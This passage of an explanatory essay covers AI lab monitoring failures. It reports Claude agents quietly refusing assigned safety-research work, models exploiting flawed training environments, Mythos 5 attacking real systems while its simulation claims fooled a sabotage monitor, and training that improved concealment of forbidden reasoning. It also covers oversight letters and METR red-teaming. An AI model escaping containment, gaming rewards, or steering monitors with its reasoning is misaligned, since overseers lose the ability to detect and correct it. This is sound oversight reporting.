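OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out plans for better monitoring and alerting, more monitoring of agents' chains of thought, and a more centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process seems most relevant to what happened in June, when staff investigated an alert and decided to carry on. More alerts would not have helped them, and could leave staff with less time to investigate each one.

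Anthropic had a milder failure of attention in an experiment on safety research. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that would seem harmless to a monitor but would make a model misaligned. They shared a notebook, and a program scored their output. One agent objected to inventing new ways to get past safety monitoring and wrote in the notebook that it would only refine existing methods. Other agents read the note and did the same.

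The scores continued to look normal. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the researchers had mostly been following the scores and summaries. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation. The agents had described the fault there in plain language, so nobody had to search millions of transcripts to find it.

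thezvi has some sympathy for the agents, since Anthropic had asked them for something that could easily be dangerous, and sees the episode as a failure of process rather than of alignment. On that view an agent should be free to refuse openly. That would also help reviewers, because an open refusal reaches them without anyone having to look for it.

### The backlog in training environments

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also had more flags than its staff could handle. The flags concerned its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A flawed environment may reward cheating, or set a task that is impossible without cheating, and Anthropic has found that such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

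Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each one the monitors flagged. Anthropic was producing environments faster than ever, and problems began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them, as in the overloaded queue described earlier.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before it returned to training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Pausing changes is a very effective way to clear a review backlog, but a company competing to release models can't do it often.

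Reviewers also made mistakes on the flags they handled. In some cases they dismissed a valid flag as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training for longer than it should have. The cause could be alert fatigue, ordinary misjudgement or unclear rules, and Anthropic's account isn't enough to tell which. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make its monitors more precise. Stricter criteria make each flag take longer to review, but more precise monitors would raise fewer flags.

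To see what the flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment shows why somebody should read the dismissed flags carefully, but it can't show how much harm they did, because a model trained only on flawed environments is an extreme case.

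### Reasoning that persuaded a monitor

After the intrusions, Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the first three. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifier in auto mode would have blocked two of the three. New offline monitors that read an agent's chain of thought would have missed the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying, which involved Mythos 5, but would have caught the others.

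Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody was coming to real harm. Howe and Carroll had found the same weakness in small models. A leading developer had built this monitor specifically to detect sabotage and recklessness, and the record it was reading was of a real attack.

People had made a similar mistake in July, when Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model usually kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

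In one of these experiments, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, without the preceding reasoning. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a reviewer, human or AI, could better assess such a transcript by reading the tool results before the agent's explanation. This would not suit auto mode's classifier, which never sees tool results, but it could work for offline review.

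The chain of thought may also have become less trustworthy for some models. Anthropic tries to keep a model's reasoning out of the calculation of its reward, to avoid teaching the model to hide things. Several errors let the reasoning in anyway, affecting an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. In tests where a monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos Preview was noticeably better at concealing forbidden behaviour. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed almost all the sources of such errors, and then found others.

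### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these failures comes from the companies themselves. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August to ask for the logs of the first three incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

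Casar also argued that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This was a fair criticism at the time, since Anthropic started its search only after another company's announcement. Anthropic's later tests suggest that monitors would have caught most of the intrusions if they had been running on those transcripts. The main failure in the first three incidents was therefore that the monitors did not cover the transcripts, but extending the offline monitors alone would still have left the Mythos 5 incident undetected.

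The letter also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs, and whose job it was to review them. A sealed environment should have no internet connections, so a simple program could raise an alert at the first one without anyone having to read a transcript or decide what the model believed. This check would be much less useful where some traffic is legitimate, as in AISI's test.

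Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others test their own monitors on it. METR's investigation should reach further, because the agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

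thezvi welcomes how much Anthropic has disclosed, but doubts the argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model. If the company did not notice real intrusions until it went looking for them, it may not notice subtler behaviour either. (thezvi overstates the case slightly by writing that the models had open internet access 141,006 times. That was the number of runs in which Anthropic thought they could have obtained it.) thezvi also objects to leaving any category of activity completely unmonitored, and would prefer a small random chance of review for everything an agent does.

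A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March independently testing Anthropic's monitoring by trying to defeat it. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. As thezvi observes, this is less comforting than it first sounds, because it means Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. In high-risk tests, a classifier now ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The company's longer-term aim is "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical AI development work and having AI analyse the logs. Wider coverage will produce more flags. Unless the monitors become more precise, the researchers who now read about 50 transcripts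 a week will have to read more, or the filter will have to discard more before transcripts reach them.
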